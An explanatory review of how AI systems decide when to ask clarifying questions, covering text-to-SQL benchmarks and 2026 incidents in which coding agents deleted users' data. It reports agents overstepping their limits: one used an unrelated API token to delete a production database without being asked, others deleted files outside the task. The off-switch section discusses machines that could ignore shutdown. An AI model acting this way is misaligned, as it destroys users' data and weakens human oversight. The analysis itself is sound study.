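When users could say only that an answer was wrong, accuracy after four rounds was just 36.5%, so the content of the replies matters much more than the extra attempts. When the model could stop once it judged that no ambiguity remained, accuracy reached only 59.6%. GPT-4 Turbo thus showed the same pattern that Li and colleagues found in Opus two years later.

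Sphinteract depends on the user to notice that the first answer is wrong. The simulated user in the tests always noticed, but people using NaLIR without its dialogue missed most of its wrong results, so in practice Sphinteract would never ask many of its questions.

AmbiSQL (Ding, Lin and Zeng, 2025) asks the user about ambiguous phrases before it writes any SQL. It finds these phrases by giving a language model a list of ambiguity types and having it mark the doubtful parts of the request. If a user wants to count the drivers who were born after the Vietnam War ended and have been "ranked 2", AmbiSQL asks whether the war's end means a date or a year, and which column "ranked" refers to. It offers the options in menus with samples of the data, then rewrites the request to include the user's answers.

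On 40 ambiguous questions, AmbiSQL raised the accuracy of an existing text-to-SQL system from 42.5% to 92.5%. About 87% of the ambiguities it marked were real, and it found 89% of those that human annotators had identified. But every question in the set was ambiguous, so the test doesn't measure how often AmbiSQL would interrupt someone whose request was already clear. Rewriting a request can also drop other details from it, a risk that Xu and colleagues measured with SpecBridge.

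AskWise runs its candidate queries first, then asks only about choices that changed the answer. In an example from Liang, Mei and Fan (2026), a user wants total revenue. Three completed orders come to $100, and a pending order has no amount on record. SQL skips the missing value, so the total is $100 whether or not pending orders count. A program that merged queries with identical results, as the adversarial method in *Probing Ambiguity* does, would not ask whether to include pending orders. But if somebody later enters $50 for the pending order, the total becomes $150 with pending orders and stays $100 without them.

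AskWise therefore runs each query both on the current data and on versions of the data that a correction might produce. It asks about a choice only if changing that choice alone can change the answer. It stops asking once all remaining combinations of choices give the same answer, even if some choices are still open. For example, a user who says that only completed orders count never has to look up the missing amount.

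Liang and colleagues tested this on 120 sales tasks. Each task involved one choice about meaning and three about duplicate records, which gave 16 possible combinations. A program that asked about every choice put four questions to the user each time, and 79% of them could not have affected the answer. A program that ran a single query and asked nothing was wrong in 30% of trials. AskWise asked 0.84 questions on average and was always right, but it ran about 13 queries per task. That is quick on a small database, but with billions of rows it may take longer than waiting for the user to reply.

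A second test suggests that matching results fairly often hide a real difference between queries. The researchers took 1,206 pairs of competing queries from AmbiQT and swapped two values in one column. In 424 cases, the two queries agreed before the swap and disagreed after it. The swaps were artificial, so the share in real databases could be lower.

AskWise was always right partly because its list of possibilities always included the correct one. When two language models had to write the candidate queries for a sample of AmbiQT questions, about 30% of the correct answers were missing from their lists. A clarifying question can recover a missing reading only if it lets the user reply freely.

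### What a question costs

A question is worth asking if it improves the answer by enough to justify the interruption. Take the scoring from TrustSQL, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses c, and let k be the cost of bothering the user. If the program is right with probability p now and would be right with probability r after the reply, asking pays when

r − p > k / (1 + c)

With k = 0.1 and c = 1, a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least five percentage points. With c = 10, the threshold falls below one point. An assistant whose mistakes are ten times as harmful to the user should therefore be willing to interrupt much more often.

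Some questions don't help because the user doesn't know the answer. A motor racing fan can say what "ranked 2" means in a race, but may not know whether the database stores it in the `rank` or `position` column. Zhao and colleagues therefore ruled out SQL terms in Sphinteract's questions. Even when a question is in plain English, such as one about a missing order amount, the user may have to ask a colleague. A program that gets "I don't know" still has to choose an interpretation, and the formula for information gain doesn't account for how likely that reply is.

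### Questions that depend on each other, and users who change their minds

All these designs assume that a request has a fixed set of open choices and that the user's intention doesn't change while the program works through them. In *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on conversations where one or both assumptions fail.

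In what the researchers call chain ambiguity, the second question depends on the reply to the first. If a user asks which coaches had "disappointing seasons", the program has to find out whether that means a losing record overall or poor results away from home. If the user means the overall record, the program must also ask whether to use the team's record for the whole season or only for the games under that coach. The researchers kept an example only if a different first reply would have removed or changed the second question.

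Models raised both questions in under 5% of these conversations. Asking more often made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked something in 9.7% of conversations and Qwen2.5-72B in 60.1%, but they found both ambiguities in only 0.6% and 1.2%. Even when the researchers supplied the first question and its reply, the best model raised the second only 13.8% of the time. In the example about coaches, two models settled on a losing record and then, without asking, counted the coach's own games, but the user wanted the team's games.

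Intent drift is when a user withdraws or replaces part of an earlier request, for instance by saying "Do not limit it to 2000–2010" after seeing the first query. All 12 models registered the change at least 94.9% of the time, but only about half of their new queries were correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that models notice a change but struggle to work out what it replaces. The strongest evidence is that removing a condition was the hardest kind of change for 10 of the 12 models, even though it leaves the simplest SQL.

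The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The test for registering the change was lenient, since a model passed if its new query dropped anything from the old one. The questions also come from BIRD, where the four newer models in Xu and colleagues' study got only 49% to 74% right even without a change of mind. Much of the failure after a change may therefore come from the difficulty of BIRD questions.

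Accuracy fell further when the two problems occurred together. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, handled 45.1% of conversations with only a change of mind and 27.8% of those that also had chain ambiguity. An early mistake carried over in the coaching example, where both models correctly removed the limit on years but kept counting the wrong games.

### Simulated users who always know the answer

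Most of the figures above come from conversations with simulated users. Sphinteract used a language model that read the correct SQL before answering. Qiu and colleagues took replies on AmbiQT from the benchmark's annotations, and AskWise's simulator always answered truthfully. Each simulated user had one exact target query from the start and could recognise it in any wording. Qiu, Liang, Liu and their colleagues all acknowledge that real users may be less reliable.

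Huo and colleagues compared their simulator with human experts, who played the user for seven models on 100 tasks. The models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their success rates with the simulator, compared with 0.61 for a simulator of the usual design. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks models in roughly the right order, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed with an office worker who has never seen the schema.

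Real users also disagree about what a question means. Before building Sphinteract, Zhao and colleagues gave 64 KaggleDBQA questions to seven computer scientists who knew SQL well, and at least three of them answered each question. The answers, including the benchmark's own query, all matched for only five questions, and about half the questions had no majority answer. Some answers differed only in which columns they showed. Still, a simulated user that answers from the benchmark's query represents only one of several reasonable interpretations.

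Mistaken replies would especially harm a system that discards every query a reply rules out. Suppose the manager who asked about new customers wants query B, which uses the financial year, but misreads the question and replies "calendar". The program deletes B, and no later reply can restore it. If each reply independently has a 90% chance of being right, four replies will all be right only 66% of the time. Each question also provides less information when replies can be wrong. The question about the year provides 1 bit if the manager is always right, but only 0.53 bits if the manager is right 90% of the time.

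A program could allow for this by lowering the probability of the queries that don't fit instead of deleting them. After the reply "calendar" from a manager who is right nine times out of ten, query A would rise from 0.4 to 0.72 and D from 0.1 to 0.18, while B would fall to 0.06 and C to 0.04. If the manager's next replies suggested the financial year, B's probability could rise again. But somebody would have to measure how often real users misread such questions, and that rate probably differs between a question about years and one about columns.

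## AI agents that deleted data in 2026

A model that guesses wrong on BIRD-Interact loses a point, but in 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models guessed wrong on people's servers and hard disks. The three cases below became well known because each agent deleted data its user wanted to keep. They went wrong in different ways, and a clarifying question would not have prevented all of them.

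### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It hosted its production database, the live one its customers depend on, with a company called Railway. It also had a staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

The founder, Jer Crane, told the story a day later in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Crane describes its job as a routine task in staging. It then took four steps:

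1. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match what the system expected.
2. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage in which Railway keeps a database.
3. It looked for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, which Railway's system carried out at once without asking for confirmation.

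The volume held the production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, The Verge advised readers to treat the details with caution because some came from the chatbot. A model's explanation of an earlier action can be plausible but may not match what led to the action. The command itself is better supported, since Railway published the same one. In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also agrees with Crane that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

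According to Crane's post, Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

But Crane wrote this before Railway had finished recovering the data. Railway also keeps off-site backups for emergencies, and Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered everything. The agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable. Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that by 30 April both companies said the data was back. Mallett reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the data was recovered two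 days after the deletion.

The companies still disagree about whether every Railway token has full powers. Crane says they all do, while Railway says that narrower ones existed but concedes that its setup process did not make clear which to choose.

Crane does not quote the original request, but no reading of a routine staging task includes deleting a production database, so the request was clear on that point. The agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the volume. It also exceeded its task, because nobody had asked it to delete the volume, even if the volume had belonged to staging alone, and PocketOS had created the token for another purpose. Asking Crane which environment the task concerned would not have helped, but asking for permission to delete the volume would probably have prevented the loss, unless Crane had also mistaken it for a staging volume.

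### A test copy that led back to the originals

In September a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The post is no longer on Reddit, and nobody has independently confirmed the figures. The fullest account, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), is in Russian.

The project analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

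The mirror was only partly a copy. It contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. With invented folder names, the arrangement was like this:

```
mirror\
    prices\                            a real folder in the copy
    history\  -->  project\history\    a junction to the live files
```

The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. The new script followed the junctions instead of removing them, and deleted the files they pointed to. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the rest to the live project. The script also destroyed much of the history stored by Git, the program that keeps earlier versions of a project's files, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The agent then told the developer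 to stop and read its message, because it had broken something.

This request was the clearest of the three. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) quotes it as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The agent appears to have interpreted it correctly, since its script targeted the copy, but it was mistaken about the disk.

Unlike the PocketOS agent, this one had a good reason to delete something, because the old mirror had to be removed. If it had asked "Shall I delete the old mirror?", the developer would probably have said yes and lost the same files. A list of the files due for deletion might not have helped either, because when a junction in the mirror leads to files elsewhere, Windows shows those files under the mirror's own path. A change made through a junction, like one made through a database view, can take effect somewhere nobody expected.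 The agent needed to check whether any folder in the mirror was a link, which it could have done without changing anything.

### The law professor's notes

In early November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes on constitutional law, then went to lunch. Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* that Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and Baude's current syllabus.

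Claude told Baude about the deletion and listed the deleted files in a message that the Polish magazine PC Format quoted in *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026). Claude also said it had found one wrong citation while checking the pages but had not edited the notes, so the job Baude wanted was not done either. According to a report on the Chinese portal Sina, *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude asked whether Baude could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted it to attempt a recovery. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files.

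Baude's request to "update the page numbers" may have been ambiguous. It could refer to the notes' own page numbers, as most headline writers took it, or to the textbook pages the notes cite, which better fits Claude's remark about a wrong citation. But neither reading involves deleting a syllabus, so the ambiguity does not explain the loss.

Baude has made nothing else public that explains the deletion. Cross notes that it is not known which model was used or how it reached the files, and that the cause could have been a misread instruction, a faulty tool or overly broad permissions. Claude may have assumed something about the files, or it may have run a faulty command without any particular belief about them.

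| | PocketOS | Test copy | Lecture notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the task require deleting anything? | No | Yes, the old copy | No |
| Was the request ambiguous? | Not on the point that mattered | No | Perhaps, but not about deletion |
| What went wrong? | The agent guessed that a volume served only staging | A script followed links to the live files | Unknown |
| Would "May I delete this?" have helped? | Probably | Probably not | Yes, if Claude intended the deletion |
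| Did the user get the data back? | Yes | No recovery reported | Yes |

### When to act without asking

An agent can't ask about everything, so it needs a rule for when to go ahead. Let p be the chance that its planned action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and k the cost of asking. If the reply would settle the matter, the agent should act without asking when

(1 − p) × L < k

The left side is the loss to expect from acting. The rule follows the same reasoning as the abstention threshold for text-to-SQL and the earlier test of whether a question is worth its cost, but with real losses in place of benchmark penalties. Suppose an agent is 95% confident and a question takes a minute of the user's time. A wrong query wastes ten minutes, and a wrong deletion causes a 30-hour outage like the one at PocketOS:

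| | Query | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Loss if wrong | 10 minutes | 1,800 minutes |
| Expected loss from acting | 0.5 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Cost of asking | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Decision | Act | Ask |

Rearranging the rule shows that an agent needs confidence p > 1 − k/L before it acts. That threshold is 90% for the query and about 99.94% for the deletion.

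A wrong query result can waste enough time that the agent should ask first. If a manager relies on a wrong total and loses a working day of 480 minutes, the expected loss for an agent with 95% confidence is 24 minutes. A mistaken deletion may waste little time if it can be undone. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but a deletion sent through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. If undoing a mistaken deletion takes ten minutes, the table's deletion column becomes the same as its query column, and an agent with 95% confidence can reasonably go ahead. This depends on somebody noticing the mistake within the 48 hours.

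The rule fails when the agent sees no alternative to its interpretation. It then sets p to 1, calculates an expected loss of zero, and acts no matter how large L is. An agent that is 99.99% confident also goes ahead with the deletion, because it calculates an expected loss of only 0.18 minutes. If agents that confident are actually right nine times out of ten, the true expected loss is 180 minutes.

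A designer could require the agent to assume at least some chance that it is wrong, say 1%, whatever its own estimate. If asking takes one minute, the agent would then have to ask whenever the possible loss exceeded 100 minutes. But the agent also has to estimate the loss, and the same false belief that lowers its doubt lowers that estimate too. By its own account, the PocketOS agent took the volume for a staging volume, and the September agent's script treated the mirror as a disposable copy. If either agent had put the possible loss at ten minutes, the expected loss at 1% doubt would have been 0.1 minutes, less than the minute needed to ask, and it would have gone ahead.

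The estimate of the loss therefore has to be independent of the agent's beliefs about its target. A designer can assign a high loss to every command of a certain kind, such as those that delete volumes. The system that stores the data can also intervene, since it records what is using each volume. Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a person typing the volume's name.

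### The off-switch game

AI researchers have a more general argument for why a machine should let people stop it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, described what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. The machine has to learn this from what the person does and says. It should therefore treat an instruction as evidence about what the person wants and weigh it with other evidence, instead of optimising for the instruction's literal wording.

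*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applies this to shutdown. A machine is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which may be negative. The machine can act, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can announce the action and wait. If it waits, a person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and switch the machine off when U is negative. The three options are worth:

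- act: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- wait: E[max(U, 0)]

E means the expected value given the machine's beliefs. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

The earlier example fits this game if a correct action saves the user ten minutes and a question still costs one minute:

| | Query | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,800 = −80.5 |
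| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for approval | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 |

The agent should run the query and ask about the deletion, as before. The results agree because the advantage of waiting over acting, before subtracting the burden of asking, is exactly (1 − p) × L, the loss that the person would prevent.

The game also has the same weakness as the rule. A machine that is certain U is positive gains nothing by waiting, so it will act without asking if asking has even a slight drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should keep machines uncertain about their objectives.

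### Objections to relying on uncertainty

The PocketOS agent was wrong about what the volume contained. It did not need to be less certain about Crane's goals, since any model could have inferred that a company wants to keep its production database. U depends on both facts and goals, so the mathematics covers both, but an AI system that is suitably uncertain about human values may still be overconfident about facts such as what a volume contains.

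The argument also assumes that the person decides well. Suppose a tired reviewer approves half of the harmful deletions. Waiting then yields 9.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,800 − 1 = −36.5 minutes, and the agent would do better to leave the volume alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive to defer weakens when people make mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that simply obeys. This argument for overriding people depends on the robot having a good model of them. The paper also examines what happens when the model is wrong, and suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience.

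Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) constructs cases in which programmers have made an error in the machine's set of possible goals. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) The machine can then treat a shutdown command as carrying no useful information and ignore it. An agent that has left the correct interpretation off its list is in a similar position, because no amount of reasoning about the remaining interpretations will lead it to stop.

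Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a related problem he calls fully updated deference. As a machine learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. A defender can reply that a machine no longer needs correction once it has really learned what people want, but this works only if the truth was among the possibilities it started with. Otherwise, the machine may become confident in whichever wrong answer best fits the evidence.

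The person may also know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for this reason, even a machine assisting a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid shutdown. In September, neither the developer nor the agent had the necessary information at hand. The developer would probably have approved deleting the mirror, and that approval would have made the agent's script look safer than it was.

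These objections limit what a designer can expect from the off-switch game, though they do not refute its mathematics. The game gives a machine a reason to ask when the machine has detected its own uncertainty and the person can resolve it. At most one of those conditions held in September.

### Removing details from software tasks

To test whether coding agents recognise unclear requests, researchers have removed information from tasks and observed what the agents do. In *HumanEvalComm* (2025), Wu and Fard rewrote short programming problems to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. Models wrote code instead of asking a question in more than 60% of responses.

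Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used larger tasks in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*. They started with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported to open-source projects, each with tests that check the repair. A language model condensed each report into a summary without some of the details that a programmer would need. The researchers then compared agents in three situations:

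- The agent received the full report.
- It received only the summary.
- It received the summary and could question a simulated user who had the full report.

Interaction improved agents' performance by up to 74% over working from the summary alone, so the models could use the answers to their questions. They were much worse at judging when they needed to ask. Without explicit encouragement, they tended to start work straight away, and they had trouble telling complete reports from condensed ones.

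*Ask or Assume?* (2026) tries to fix this by using one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. On condensed SWE-bench tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the pair solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. PlanPool produced a similar gain on database tasks, where keeping the questions outside the model's own text made the model ask more of them.

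Some missing details do not matter. *LHAW* (2026) removes goals, constraints, inputs or context from long office and programming tasks, then runs agents on the shortened versions. It sorts the omissions by whether they make agents fail, make their results vary, or leave the outcome unchanged. Asking about an omission that leaves the outcome unchanged wastes the user's time, so a test that rewards every question would also reward unnecessary ones.

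These experiments are good evidence that agents ask too little when a request lacks information, but weak evidence about the three deletions, where the users had given the agents enough information about what they wanted. A wrong guess in these tests also usually leads to nothing worse than a failed task, so the tests cannot show whether agents become more careful as the possible loss grows. Ji and colleagues did vary the danger in their server-maintenance tasks, but this made almost no difference to how often agents acted.

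### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. It should also stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and responsibly handle any access they have given it. By that standard, it was wrong to use a token for web domains to delete a volume, whatever the volume contained.

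The constitution also says that waiting for a person on long tasks can waste a great deal of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It calls for special caution with destructive actions, and says that the moment before one is generally when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This is the act-or-ask rule in words, but it partly addresses the rule's main weakness by making the decision to pause depend on the kind of action and not only on Claude's confidence. Another passage tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions that the people it works for would prohibit if asked. That is harder to apply, since an agent has to think of the question before it can predict the answer.

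OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user. In ordinary conversation, models should usually attempt an answer and state their assumptions, unless a wrong one would do too much harm. In 2025 OpenAI added guidance for agents, which should work within a scope agreed with the user, limit side effects and tell the user about them. An agent can state its assumptions alongside a query's result, but it has to state them before it deletes data.

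Neither document guarantees what a model will do. The constitution was three months old when Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the PocketOS volume, and that agent had further instructions from Cursor and from PocketOS. In its explanation to Crane, it quoted one that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Taken literally, that rule covers only Git commands, not calls to a hosting company's API. The agent still treated the deletion as an even worse case of what the rule prohibited, which is surely the reading its author would have wanted. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice to a model, and that the limits have to be built into the tokens and the API.
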